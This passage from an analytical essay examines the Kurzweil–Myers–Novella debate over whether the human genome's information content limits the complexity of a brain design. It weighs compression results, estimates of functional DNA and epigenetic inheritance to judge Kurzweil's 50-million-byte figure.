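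Rennie blamed the episode on "biology's most flawed metaphor", the idea that DNA is a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but stretches of DNA don't correspond to pieces of brain in this way. His criticism applies much better to the sentence in *Wired* about the design being in the genome than to Kurzweil's fuller argument, because Kurzweil had been saying since 2001 that the genome specifies processes and is too small to list their results.

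### The chip and the seed

In the second post, Myers made another comparison with computers, imagining someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must need very little information. He added that even a perfect software copy of the chip would not include the game *Halo: Reach*. People can buy the game, but they can't buy the software for a human brain, so Kurzweil would have to reverse-engineer that as well.

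Kurzweil had already conceded part of this. Ganapati had reported his view that a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. Rennie had found this the most infuriating part of Ganapati's article, because computers without software "might as well be snow globes". But Kurzweil expected the missing content to come from learning. A child learns a language without anyone working out how to install it, whereas nobody can teach a processor to be Microsoft Word by showing it documents. If the brain's "software" is learned content, Kurzweil had excluded it from his estimate and did not need to reverse-engineer it.

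The comparison is also flawed because a chip's transistors correspond to a brain's neurons, and Kurzweil had measured the instructions for making neurons, not their number. The equivalent for Intel would be the files from which it manufactures the chip. Those files limit how complicated the chip's design can be, but they don't limit the software that people later write for it. With this correction, the analogy supports Kurzweil on the brain's innate design and Myers on the adult mind.

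Myers had put the argument better a few lines earlier, without the chip. He wrote that if a "seed of information" starts a process, and many later interactions "add progressively more information", then measuring the seed gives no upper limit on the complexity of the process. For example, a million-byte installer can leave a program of many billions of bytes on a computer, because it downloads most of what it installs.

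That reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Kurzweil's inequality assumes a program that receives nothing from outside, and the installer can exceed the limit because it is connected to a network. Myers's argument therefore depends on his assertion that an embryo resembles the installer. But most of the interactions he described take place between cells of the same embryo, and it is far from obvious that these add information in the technical sense.

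### No brain before its environment

On The NESS, Novella objected to Kurzweil's statement that the genome constrains the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. Novella wrote that, from a developmental point of view, no brain exists before that interaction. He asked whether Kurzweil meant a newborn's brain, which differs a great deal from an adult's.

Novella then tried a charitable reading, on which Kurzweil was separating the brain's design from its contents, as one might separate a computer from its software. He thought this still failed because the design itself depends on input. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, and binocular vision needs practice with both eyes. The motor system has to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella's examples were whole brain systems that organise themselves in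 response to use, whereas Myers had written about proteins. Novella concluded that Kurzweil either overestimated how tightly the genome limits the brain or underestimated how much information development adds.

This is the most damaging objection to the wording of Kurzweil's letter. He draws the line at the brain's first contact with its environment, but the body around a growing brain is part of that environment from the start. The objection does less damage to the letter's purpose. Nearly every infant gets light, gravity and speech, and Kurzweil already expected to train his machines, so he could give them similar input. He would then need to know how much of the brain's organisation comes from the input and how much from the rules for responding to it. Novella's examples show that the input is necessary, but not how much it contributes.

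Novella was also too generous to Kurzweil when he wrote that nobody in the dispute was arguing that the brain's design is in the genome. Kurzweil did think that the genome contains the brain's structural plan. He denied only that he meant to extract the plan from there.

### Snowflakes and repeated modules

Myers responded more carefully to Kurzweil's other argument, that the brain consists largely of repeated modules. He agreed that the cortex has layers and broad arrays of similar elements. Pyramidal neurons, for instance, share many recognisable features. But he said that each one is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome specifies neither the differences between them nor how any one cell branches. He argued that these differences matter because a brain whose pyramidal neurons were all identical would not work. He added that a uniform array would be especially useless for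 emulating Kurzweil's own brain.

Kurzweil's August 2010 proposal was not to copy a particular person's brain, so that last remark does not apply to it. He did have an answer to the point about a generic brain, because he had said for years that the modules vary at random within limits set by the genome. If that is all the variation there is, a designer can reproduce it with a short rule that sets how far each copy can vary. Real snowflakes grow in much this way. Their shapes vary endlessly, but they all follow the same physics of ice and differ mainly in the temperature and humidity they met on the way down.

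Novella's version of the objection is harder to answer because he denied that the variation is merely random. He wrote that each repetition of a module has a "novel and meaningful pattern" of connections to other parts of the brain and to the body. A short rule for random variation would not reproduce a meaningful pattern. Kurzweil had acknowledged that the connections contain information but said that they too are massively redundant. Novella thought Kurzweil had dismissed the difficulty.

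Novella accepted Kurzweil's point for the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view and the patterns are fairly simple and repetitive. He thought this was why attempts to reverse-engineer that region had gone furthest, and warned against treating it as typical. He knew of no comparable map in the regions responsible for abstract thought. Nobody could say how a pattern of connections amounts to a particular word, or how it links the word's meaning to its spelling and pronunciation. His argument shows that Kurzweil had not established how redundant these connections are, but not that they lack redundancy, since Novella's main complaint was that nobody yet knew how complex the problem is.

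### Four objections and a verdict

Myers closed his second post with four objections. He called Kurzweil's argument for the brain's simplicity "deeply flawed and irrelevant". He said that Kurzweil had not quantified how much people know about the brain, and he thought that decades of research had only begun to explain it. He also objected that the word "exponential" does not solve every problem and that Kurzweil had not explained how the reverse-engineering would work.

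Only Myers's complaint about simplicity concerns the genome. His others would stand even if Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes were right, and they don't rely on the false idea that Kurzweil meant to compute a brain from DNA. Myers illustrated his complaint about exponential growth with a penny in the bank, which will not become a million dollars in 20 years. At 5 per cent interest it would grow exponentially and still be worth less than three cents. To reach a million dollars it would have to double about every nine months. Knowing that growth is exponential is therefore not enough to predict a date. Myers's complaint about method was less fair, since Kurzweil had listed several kinds of research in his letter, though he did not explain how their results would add up to an understanding of the whole brain.

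Novella was "closer to Myers' position". He thought Kurzweil misunderstood key aspects of brain development, that this doomed his arguments, and that he should check his ideas with neuroscientists. He wrote that some of Kurzweil's flaws "border on crankery", but he also found him provocative and sometimes insightful, and would not casually dismiss him. On forecasting, Novella placed himself somewhere between the two men because he accepted that some technologies improve exponentially. He thought Myers was too harsh and unwilling to give Kurzweil partial credit where he had earned it.

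## The view that the genome limits an equally able program but not a simulated brain

Kurzweil and Myers never settled which kind of program the 50 million bytes were supposed to limit. In the letter that Myers quoted, Kurzweil said he was answering the notion that "a comparable system" would take trillions of lines of code. He could have meant a brain simulation, which reproduces the workings of an actual brain, or an equally able program, which does what a brain can do by any method, just as a calculator can match a clerk at long division without simulating the clerk.

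Three weeks after Myers's second post, the blogger ewjordan (2010) argued in *Complexity of Intelligence* that the dispute depends on the difference between simulating a brain and writing an equally able program. The blogger thought a working simulation would probably need more than 50 million bytes, for many of the reasons Myers gave, but that an equally able program almost certainly would not. The blogger called the dispute a draw, but added that people who work on artificial intelligence want to match the brain's abilities and have no interest in copying the physical brain.

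### Programs in DNA and programs on a computer

The argument compares two sets of programs, meaning ways of processing information. One set contains every program that cells could build by developing from some sequence of DNA, and the other contains every program that a computer could run. Anyone who thinks that minds are wholly physical should accept that some programs in each set are intelligent.

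The next step connects how common intelligent programs are with how many bits it takes to specify one. Suppose one program in 1,024 can do some task, and two people have the same randomly ordered list of programs. One can identify a working program to the other by its position on the list. The first working program will probably turn up around the thousandth position, and a number of that size takes about ten bits. If only one program in 2,048 worked, it would take about eleven. The relation is logarithmic, since each halving of the share of programs that work adds one bit, though ewjordan calls it inverse.

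By the same reasoning, if cells can build an intelligent brain from 400 million bits (50 million bytes), at least one DNA program in 2^400,000,000 is intelligent, because random bits would produce the right sequence that often. If intelligent programs are at least as common on a computer, one of them should take about 50 million bytes or fewer.

The argument therefore depends on whether intelligence is much rarer among computer programs than among DNA programs. The blogger's general rule is that a problem solved in N bytes in one language should take roughly N bytes or fewer in another, unless the first language is specially suited to the problem or the second is specially unsuited to it. For example, a logic puzzle may take a few lines in Prolog, which is designed for logical deduction, and far more in Fortran, which is designed for numerical work.

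On this view, Myers's argument requires something between the DNA and the finished brain that lets unusually little information specify intelligence. ewjordan grants that chemistry is especially good at some tasks, such as folding proteins, arranging atoms into stable structures and making objects that copy themselves. DNA would not exist if it were bad at these. But intelligence is not a by-product of how cells work, and bacteria live without it. Evolution added a great deal that chemistry does not provide, but it did so by changing DNA, so the genome's size already accounts for that contribution.

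This argument is a reasonable guess rather than the "remarkably simple proof" the blogger calls it, because nobody knows how to compare DNA with a computer's language. Either could be the more compact, so the argument can justify "roughly N bytes" but not "or fewer", and certainly not the blogger's claim that the program would very probably fit. Kurzweil's assumption that much of the brain's DNA concerns the upkeep of cells could support that claim by leaving spare room. If only 5 million of the 50 million bytes mattered to intelligence, a computer's language could be ten times worse than DNA and the program would still fit. The blogger expected the real program to be smaller than 50 million bytes by orders of magnitude, but left the reasons for another post.

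DNA may also not be a typical language. Only intelligent creatures ask how many bytes intelligence takes, and they exist only where some chemistry could encode intelligence in few enough bytes for it to evolve. The essayist Tim Tyler similarly argues in *How long before superintelligence?* that nobody can tell whether the human brain arose through a series of lucky flukes, so its existence is little evidence of how hard the problem is. This selection effect makes it somewhat more likely that DNA suits intelligence unusually well, though nobody can say by how much.

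### Why the simulation can't be the shorter program

Part of the blogger's position needs no guessing. A faithful simulation of a human brain could do what the brain does, so it would itself be an equally able program. The shortest equally able program therefore can't be longer than the shortest simulation. If the simulation is of a typical brain, grown from the genome with ordinary surroundings and ordinary luck, Kurzweil's inequality extends to

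K(equally able program) ≤ K(simulation) ≤ K(genome) + c

where c is still the cost of describing the decoder, meaning the cell machinery and physical law that turn DNA into a body. The right-hand part holds because a computer could in principle grow the brain by following the chemistry of the embryo.

So the genome does limit a simulation of a typical brain, but the limit is useless if c is enormous. A simulation of one particular adult must also include that person's memories and accidents of growth. Kurzweil estimated on Edge that a list of the connections alone would fill 23 trillion bytes, and the genome's limit doesn't apply to that list.

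An equally able program can avoid much of c, because it can leave out any chemistry that contributes nothing to intelligence.

### How large the decoder could be

The genetic code, the part of the decoder that gives each of the 64 three-letter groups its meaning, takes only 281 bits, or 35 bytes. The enzymes that read the DNA are large and complicated, but Kurzweil had already counted the genes for them.

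The fertilised egg is harder to account for. In an online discussion of the dispute that August, one participant argued that the egg adds very little information, so the genome tightly limits the description length of the embryonic brain. The participant was confident that well under seven billion bits could describe a process for generating that brain's structure and connections. The participant also argued that epigenetic inheritance does not undermine this limit, because specifying the machinery of the known mechanisms takes hundreds of times as much genetic information as those mechanisms can pass on.

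That ratio is wrong for the amount of information the best-known mechanism could hold, but roughly right for the amount it does pass on. Cells attach small chemical marks to DNA at about 28 million sites in each copy of the genome. If each site is either marked or unmarked, the marks could hold 28 million bits, or 3.5 million bytes. Only about 20,000 bits of DNA are needed to specify the three main enzymes that place and copy them. But the early embryo removes most of the marks it inherits. The best-established of those that remain affect one or two hundred genes, which a child uses differently depending on which parent they came from. At one bit per gene, that is a couple of hundred bits. Even the full 3.5 million bytes would add only 7 per cent to Kurzweil's 50 million bytes.

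The participant was still wrong to call the figure "tight." Seven billion bits is slightly more than the whole uncompressed genome contains, so it is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower.

Physical law is the remaining factor, and protein folding shows what it contributes. The gene for RHEB, one of Myers's two examples, takes 138 bytes to list the protein's 184 amino acids and has no instructions for folding the chain. If each amino acid could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^184 possible shapes, or about 10^88. Yet small proteins commonly fold within seconds, because their amino acids attract and repel one another and the surrounding water.

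A computer would have to calculate what chemistry does, and the program could be written in two very different ways. One program would apply the equations that govern electrons and atomic nuclei to every atom. It could be short, because the equations fit on a page, but it would be far too slow to use. A newborn's brain has more than 10^25 atoms, and the program would have to follow them, and those of the rest of the embryo, through nine months of growth. The other program would use learned shortcuts. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, they fill some 370 million bytes, more than seven times Kurzweil's estimate for the entire genome. AlphaFold 2 also uses large libraries of related proteins. A shorter program might do as well, so 370 million bytes may not be the minimum, but it is the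 size of a practical program for one task that chemistry does without any program.

The value of c therefore depends on whether running time is limited. Description length ignores running time, so by that measure the decoder could be quite small, consisting of a page of physics and a description of an egg. If the program has to finish in a practical amount of time, the decoder could be many times larger than the genome. ewjordan and Myers are right that a usable simulation needs far more than the DNA, but they haven't shown this for description length, the measure on which Kurzweil's argument rests.

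### What chemistry does not obviously provide

An equally able program has no need to fold proteins unless thinking depends on it. Consider a simple kind of learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Many synapses detect this with the NMDA receptor, a protein channel that opens fully only when the sending neuron has released its chemical signal and the receiving neuron is already active. One common form of the receptor uses two kinds of protein chain, with about 2,400 amino acids between them, which take some 1,800 bytes of DNA. A programmer can write a crude version of the same rule as

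w ← w + r × a × b

where w is the strength of the connection, r sets the speed of learning, and a and b measure the activity of the two neurons. Here the computer has the shorter program, because multiplication comes built into its hardware and a cell has to make a molecule that behaves like a multiplier. The comparison flatters the computer a little, since the receptor does more than the formula does. The missing behaviour might be trivial, or it might be part of what makes brains good at learning.

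Long multiplication is a clearer case. A computer multiplies two ten-digit numbers with an instruction or two, while a human brain needs years of schooling and usually pencil and paper. So each language has some tasks built in, and the blogger's claim depends on intelligence consisting mostly of tasks like strengthening a connection and hardly at all of tasks like folding a protein. That seems plausible for any job that neurons do by passing signals, because a simple formula can often stand in for a signal. It would seem implausible if neurons turned out to do much of their computing through the detailed behaviour of folded molecules.

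Researchers could test this by replacing each neuron in a model of a small nervous system with a simple formula and seeing which abilities disappear. If only restoring the chemistry brought those abilities back, the decoder would be contributing something special to intelligence. Researchers could also compare the size of a small animal's genome with the size of a program that reproduces its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes. If a program of a few thousand bytes could match everything the worm does and learns, DNA would hardly look like an especially good language for behaviour.

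One short program is enough to prove that c is small, but a long one cannot prove that c is large, because there may be a shorter one that nobody has found. Only repeated failure by able people to shorten it would suggest that c is large.

Tyler expected machine intelligence, once it existed, to provide an independent estimate of how complex the design has to be. Current AI systems provide part of that estimate. Their artificial neurons do little more than multiply, add and apply a simple function, yet the systems can now do many things that only people could do before, so those abilities at least do not depend on the chemistry of cells. The systems' size is much harder to interpret, because most of it is learned content rather than design.

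### Whether physical law could carry part of the design

Tyler also raised an objection that would defeat the whole calculation. He wrote that a protein's form depends on its DNA sequence, the cell around it and the laws of physics. He thought it safe to ignore the cell's contribution but not that of physics. The anthropic principle holds that the universe people observe must permit intelligent observers. If such observers require the laws of physics to encode some of the brain's design, he argued, then those laws do encode it. The information could be in apparently arbitrary constants such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Tyler concluded that nobody could yet put a limit on how much of the design physics encodes.

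The suggestion is less absurd than it sounds, because a constant with endless digits can hold unlimited information. The first 30 billion decimal digits of one constant could hold about 100 billion bits, well over ten times as many as the genome holds.

When Tyler repeated the argument in the online discussion, the participant who had defended the genome's limit replied that physical constants have not changed since the Cambrian began about 540 million years ago, while changes in genomes have produced the brains of humans, dolphins, parrots and octopuses. The participant also doubted that digits beyond the first hundred or so mattered. Tyler answered that the propensity to make brains could have been in physics from the beginning, and that tiny changes can have large effects, as they do in billiards. He thought that changing even a constant's thousandth decimal place would probably stop new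 brains from maturing properly.

Tyler was right that the Cambrian argument is not enough. A programmer can turn one short program into a very different one by editing a few lines, while both rely on the same huge library of ready-made code. The edits account for the differences between the programs, but we can't infer the size of the library from them. Similarly, the history of genomes shows that the difference between an octopus's brain and a parrot's lies in their DNA, but physics could still supply a large shared part of every brain's design.

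The point about digits is much stronger. In billiards, a tiny change can alter the outcome, but a design has to produce a working brain across many different outcomes. The atoms in identical twins' embryos never follow the same paths, yet both twins usually grow working brains from nearly the same DNA. Heat jostles the molecules in every cell far more than a change in the thousandth digit of a constant would, so it would swamp any instruction stored that far down.

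The digits of physical constants that could matter contain very little information. Present theories of particles and the universe leave about 26 constants that physicists have to measure because they cannot calculate them. At a hundred digits each, far more than anyone has measured, these come to about 8,600 bits, or 1,100 bytes. The equations add little more. Physical processes carry out an enormous amount of computation as an embryo develops, as they do when a protein folds, but the laws of physics seem to contribute almost no information about brains in particular.

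The reply is therefore right on the narrow point, and Tyler's objection gives no good reason to think that c is large. But his forecast did not depend on c being large. He wrote that even if the brain's design fits on a CD-ROM, there would be far too many possible designs of that size to search.

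## How much information the human genome holds

At two bits for each of its 3.1 billion base pairs, the uncompressed human genome takes up 775 million bytes, slightly too much for a CD-ROM like Tyler's, which holds about 700 million. Kurzweil's starting figure of 800 million bytes is therefore close, but his reduction of it to 50 million is questionable.

In 2010 nobody had read the whole sequence. According to UC Santa Cruz (2022), about 8 per cent of the genome remained unread for more than twenty years after the first working draft, because of the limits of sequencing technology. The Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium, an international team, then filled the gaps, adding nearly 200 million base pairs. At two bits each, these take up about 50 million bytes, which is by coincidence the amount Kurzweil allowed for the entire genome after compression. The addition did not change his starting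 figure of three billion base pairs, which already included the missing part. It gave programmers a complete human genome to test their compression programs on.

### What the best programs achieve

A modern genome compressor reads the sequence in order and, before each letter, assigns a probability to each of A, C, G and T. It then stores the actual letter in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that letter, so it saves space only where it predicts well. A program that cannot predict the next letter gives each one a probability of 0.25 and uses two bits. If a program gives the correct letter a probability of 0.97, it uses only 0.04 bits. If it gives 0.97 to a wrong letter and 0.01 to each of the others, it uses 6.6 bits.

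Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) combined several kinds of predictor in *JARVIS3*. Some learn which letter tends to follow a given short sequence. Others, called repeat models, find an earlier place where the last dozen or so letters occurred and predict that the same letter will come next. After h correct predictions and m wrong ones, a repeat model gives its next prediction a probability of (h + 1)/(h + m + 2). A small neural network can then weigh the predictions against one another.

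JARVIS3 compressed the complete T2T genome to about 539 million bytes, the best result until then in a public benchmark for the human genome. That is 1.4 bits per base pair, a saving of 30 per cent. Other specialised programs come close. The program tested in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) needed 561 million bytes for an earlier version of the human genome. The program in *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026), designed for speed as well as size, reached 1.56 bits per character on the T2T file, including its line breaks and capital letters, or a little over 600 million bytes.

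General-purpose compression programs do much worse. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, tested more than twenty of them on the first 250 million characters of the T2T file. The best needed 1.85 bits per character. Gzip needed 2.4, more than the two bits per character needed to encode each letter with a fixed two-bit code.

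A language model trained on the DNA of many species compressed the human genome to 1.47 bits per base pair, or about 570 million bytes, according to *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper. That put it fourth in the benchmark that JARVIS3 led. But unpacking the genome also requires the model itself. It has the design of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and with its small vocabulary it has roughly 86 million adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, they add about 340 million bytes, which makes the total larger than the uncompressed genome. JARVIS3 doesn't need a stored model because it builds its statistics as it reads the sequence, and the unpacking program can rebuild them the same way.

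A program would have to use only 0.13 bits per base pair to fit the genome into 50 million bytes. The best lossless result, from JARVIS3, is almost eleven times that size, and nearly seven times the 80 million bytes that Kurzweil calculated from a 90 per cent saving in a 2012 endnote. The percentage saved depends on the starting point, and JARVIS3's result is 83 per cent smaller than a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter. If Kurzweil's 90 per cent was a saving of that kind, he applied it to a figure that already included most of it. The blogger at Weird Things miscounted the bytes in 2010 but correctly predicted that the genome would still take "hundreds of megabytes" after serious compression.

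A compressor can fall far short of the shortest description of a file, as a contest run by Ribeiro and colleagues showed. One file in the contest held numbers that looked random, and ordinary programs could not shrink it. One entrant guessed that a common random-number generator had produced the numbers, tried 65,536 possible starting values, found the right one, and stored the whole file in 14 bytes. The entrant's program failed on a similar file that the organisers had made from a different starting value.

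A trick like this is unlikely to work on the genome. Its unpredictable letters come largely from mutations, which are accidents of copying and chemical damage, and no short program produces the particular mutations that accumulated over several hundred million years. Progress in compression has also slowed. Programmers have written more than forty specialised methods since 1993, and JARVIS3 beat the previous best result by about 4 million bytes, less than 1 per cent.

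### Why the repeats save so little

In his 2001 essay for Edge, Kurzweil gave Alu as his example of a redundancy to eliminate. Alu is a sequence of about 300 letters that has copied itself throughout the genome and makes up roughly a tenth of human DNA. Its million copies take up 75 million bytes uncompressed. If the copies were all identical, a program could store the sequence once and list where each copy goes. Each position takes about 13 bits, so the list would fit in less than 2 million bytes.

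Most copies of Alu are tens of millions of years old, however, and each has collected its own mutations since it arrived. A typical one now differs from the original in something like one letter out of ten. Szewczyk and Rahmann give a formula for the cost of describing one genome when another is at hand, and it works equally well for a damaged copy of a repeat:

bits per letter = h(p) + p log₂ 3

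Here p is the share of letters that have changed, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the average number of bits per letter needed to record whether it has changed. The last term is the average number needed to record which of the other three letters replaced it. When p is 0.1, the formula gives 0.47 + 0.16, or 0.63 bits per letter. A copy of Alu then takes about 24 bytes instead of 75, so a million copies would take 24 million bytes, nearly half of Kurzweil's 50 million.

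Older copies of a repeat take many more bits to store, because more of their letters have changed. A copy in which 1 per cent of the letters have changed takes 0.1 bits per letter, and one in which 30 per cent have changed takes 1.36, only slightly less than the average for the whole genome. Many of the genome's other repeats are much older than Alu. This is why a genome that is at least half repeats, by Dynomight's estimate, shrinks by only 30 per cent when compressed.

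Most of these mutations have no effect. If harmless mutations kept accumulating for another hundred million years, the repeats would become even harder to compress without the brain becoming any more complex. Kurzweil was wrong about what lossless compression can do, but it was also the wrong tool for his purpose, because it preserves every random mutation along with the instructions.

### Compressing one person's genome against another's

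Some published compressed versions of a human genome are far smaller than 50 million bytes. Chern, Ochoa and colleagues (2012), in *Reference Based Genome Compression*, reduced the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to 7 million bytes. Laud, Menghani and Keralapura (2011), in *Genome Compression Against a Reference*, reduced it to 3.7 million.

Their programs store only the differences between Watson's DNA and a standard human genome. The list is short because any two people's genomes are more than 99 per cent identical, and most of the differences are single letters. Laud and colleagues saved more space by assuming that the recipient also has a public database of common variants, so one bit is enough to record whether Watson has a given variant. In either case, the recipient needs the standard genome to rebuild Watson's, so the total is the standard genome's 500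 million bytes or more plus the few million on the list.

Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so Weird Things counted six billion letters instead of three billion. By these figures, the second copy is so similar to the first that it adds only a few million bytes to the description, so ignoring it had little effect on Kurzweil's estimate. The differences are larger in newer, more complete sequences. Szewczyk and Rahmann needed 35.6 million bytes for two human genomes, or about 18 million each, probably because the new sequences include repetitive regions that vary a great deal between people.

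Silva and colleagues compressed the chimpanzee genome using a human genome as the reference, and shrank it to 3.5 per cent of its size as a text file. The result is roughly 100 million bytes, twice Kurzweil's figure for the whole human genome, just to record the differences between two closely related species. Nearly all of those differences are mutations that had no effect on either species.

### How much of the sequence matters

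Kurzweil's estimate makes more sense as a guess at the functional fraction, the share of the genome whose exact sequence matters to the organism. Biologists estimate this share by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but harmful ones usually disappear because animals that carry them tend to leave fewer descendants. If a stretch of DNA has changed much less than old, useless repeats have, its sequence probably matters, and biologists call it constrained.

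In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated from insertions and deletions that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is constrained. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and put the share at about 10.7 per cent. At two bits a letter, these shares come to 64 million and 83 million bytes. Protein-coding exons make up only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *GeneZip*, 2026), so most of the constrained DNA must do something else, such as controlling genes.

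Kurzweil's 50 million bytes would hold 200 million uncompressed letters, or 6.5 per cent of the genome, which is a little below both estimates. The difference is easy to account for, because a constrained letter rarely needs two full bits. Many genes still specify the same protein after one letter is swapped for another, and the proteins that control genes tolerate some variation in the sites where they attach. If the average constrained letter carried 1.5 bits, the two estimates would drop to 48 million and 62 million bytes.

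Other considerations raise the number. Comparisons across species easily miss DNA that became important only recently, and the changes that set human brains apart are recent. Rands and colleagues found that only about 2 per cent of the genome has stayed constrained in both humans and mice since the two lineages separated, so the useful parts of a genome change over time.

Recording where the useful parts go also takes space. Suppose that 250 million constrained letters lie in 2.5 million runs of about a hundred letters each. Giving the length of each run and of the gap that follows it takes about 20 bits, which adds about 6 million bytes in total. If any filler of the right length would do, a program could fill the gaps with random letters and add almost nothing to that total.

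If this last condition is false, the genome bound applies only to the full 539 million bytes and not to the functional fraction. The best direct evidence for the condition comes from mice. In 2004 Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues deleted two long stretches of mouse DNA that contained no genes, 2.3 million base pairs in all, and found that the animals grew, bred and aged normally. The pufferfish *Takifugu* provides similar evidence on a larger scale. It has about as many genes as a human but a genome only an eighth as long, which would fill about 100 million bytes uncompressed. But the mice lost less than a thousandth of their DNA, and neither example would reveal a subtle effect on human intelligence.

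Weird Things objected that repeated sequences matter to growth and development in ways that biologists do not yet understand. This could be an argument against the functional estimate, which discards most repeats, but not against lossless compression, which keeps them all. Some repeats do matter. Huntington's disease, for example, results from too many repetitions of the letters CAG in one gene. But even an important repeat like this adds almost nothing to the description length, because it can be described by the three letters and the number of repetitions.

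A much larger estimate of the functional fraction comes from ENCODE, an international project to catalogue what every part of the genome does. In 2012 its researchers assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 per cent of the genome, which would be 620 million bytes. They counted any stretch of DNA that, in at least one kind of cell, was copied into RNA, had a protein attached to it, or showed certain other chemical signs of activity.

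This activity doesn't show that the sequence matters. A particular six-letter sequence occurs by chance about once in every 4,096 letters, or some 750,000 times in the genome, and a protein that recognises it may attach to many of those sites with no effect. Cells also copy introns, long stretches inside genes that they then cut out of the RNA and mostly destroy. An intron may need to be there even if its sequence doesn't matter, and specifying the length of a 10,000-letter spacer takes only about 14 bits.

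Mutation rates are also evidence against the 80 per cent figure. A child is born with about 70 new mutations, and if 80 per cent of the genome's letters mattered, more than 50 of these would damage something useful. Natural selection could not remove harmful changes at that rate. Many biologists made objections of this sort after 2012, and ENCODE researchers later stressed that biochemical activity, genetic experiments and evolutionary constraint measure different things. ENCODE supports Kurzweil's view that DNA outside the genes affects how cells use them, but it gives no reason to raise his estimate from 50 million bytes to 620 million.

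### Whether half of it is for the brain

Kurzweil attributed half of the 50 million bytes to the brain, but the brain's share depends on which genes are counted. Surveys of gene activity find that the brain uses about four-fifths of protein-coding genes. Only about a tenth of all protein-coding genes are much more active in the brain than in other organs, and that fraction depends on how "much more" is defined. If the rest of the functional DNA divides in the same proportions, the brain's share of Rands's 64 million bytes would be about 51 million by the broad count and 6 million by the narrow one, with Kurzweil's 25 million between them.

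Neither count is a true share, because most genes serve several organs. Every cell needs the genes for copying DNA, making proteins and releasing energy. RHEB, one of Myers's two examples, works throughout the body as well as in the brain. If an organ's share included every gene it uses, the liver's share would be well over half, and the shares of all the organs would add up to far more than the whole.

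A limit on the brain's design has to use the broad count. Suppose a genome has s bytes that the brain shares with other organs, b bytes that only the brain uses, and o bytes that only other organs use. A description of how to grow the brain needs s + b bytes. One can subtract o, but not s or even half of s, because the brain needs all of the shared part, such as the machinery for making proteins. So Kurzweil had good reason to think that the brain's share is less than the whole genome, but on these figures he could subtract only about a fifth.

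Regulatory DNA might justify a larger cut, because many of the stretches that switch genes on work in only one or two tissues. A gene that serves both the brain and the kidney may have separate switches for each. Nobody has a reliable count of the regulatory letters that matter only outside the brain. Even if Kurzweil was wrong to halve the figure, the mistake is at most a factor of two, far smaller than the factor of eleven between his 50 million bytes and the best lossless compression.

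### What a child inherits besides the sequence

Kurzweil thought that epigenetic information adds little. The chemical marks on DNA could hold at most 3.5 million bytes. Cells also wind their DNA around spools of proteins called histones, and chemical tags on the histones affect which genes a cell uses. One copy of the genome has about 15 million spools. If each carried four independent bits, they would hold 7.5 million bytes, and both kinds of mark together could hold at most 11 million.

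The real amount must be much smaller. Sperm replace nearly all of their histones with other proteins, neighbouring spools tend to carry the same tags, and the embryo resets many of the tags that arrive with the egg. Cloning also suggests that an egg can rebuild most of what development needs. In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell, with that cell's tags, into an egg without a nucleus. Most attempts at cloning fail, often because the egg has not fully reset the tags, so the tags do matter. But the successes show that an embryo can develop without inheriting the usual pattern of tags from egg and sperm.

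The egg also supplies information in the form of RNA from thousands of genes. Listing the amounts for all 20,000 genes, at half a byte each, would take 10,000 bytes. The mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, have their own DNA of 16,569 letters, or about 4,100 bytes. Epigenetic inheritance could add more, but even its implausible ceiling of 11 million bytes is smaller than the 19-million-byte difference between the two estimates of constrained DNA, so uncertainty about the functional fraction matters more.

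The table compares the main figures, in millions of bytes. The estimates of functional DNA allow two bits for every letter.

| Assumption | Million bytes | What the figure would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter counts and nothing is compressible | 775 | Everything that one copy of the genome specifies |
| Lossless compression, as Sousa and colleagues achieved it | 539 | The same, including the record of harmless mutations |
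| All DNA that ENCODE found active | 620 | No design, because activity does not show that the letters matter |
| Constrained DNA, by Zoonomia's estimate | 83 | The design of the whole body, if any filler would do for the rest |
| Constrained DNA, by Rands's estimate | 64 | The design of the whole body, on the same condition |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | 50 | The design of the whole body, if about 6.5 per cent of the letters matter |
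| Four-fifths of Rands's estimate | 51 | The brain's design, with the machinery it shares with other organs |
| Kurzweil's half for the brain | 25 | The brain's design, if half of the functional DNA serves only other organs |
| A tenth of Rands's estimate | 6 | Only what is peculiar to the brain, which could not grow from this part alone |
| Differences from a standard genome, as Chern and colleagues and Laud and colleagues stored them | 4 to 7 | How far one person's inherited design can differ from another's |
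| Every epigenetic mark survives and is independent | 11 | What a child could inherit through such marks in addition to the DNA sequence |

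## Can a small genome limit a brain that grows and interacts?

Myers's main objection would stand even if biologists agreed on how much of the genome matters. He held that a small "seed of information" can start a process in which later interactions keep adding information, so the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. Whether he was right depends on where an embryo can get information, and it has few possible sources.

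Suppose that someone had complete descriptions of a fertilised egg's genome, of the decoder, of everything that reached the embryo from outside, and of every random accident during its growth. With unlimited time, a computer could work out the newborn's brain from these alone. Together they amount to a description of that brain, so its shortest description can't be longer:

K(newborn's brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(decoder) + K(input) + K(noise) + k

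K(decoder) is the c in Kurzweil's simpler inequality, and it could be small if running time doesn't matter. The small constant k covers the instructions for combining the four descriptions.

The inequality assumes only that nothing else affects the embryo, so a critic who rejects it would have to name another source of information. Myers did not name one. His argument holds only if the terms other than the genome are large and contribute to the brain's design, not just to the peculiarities of one brain.

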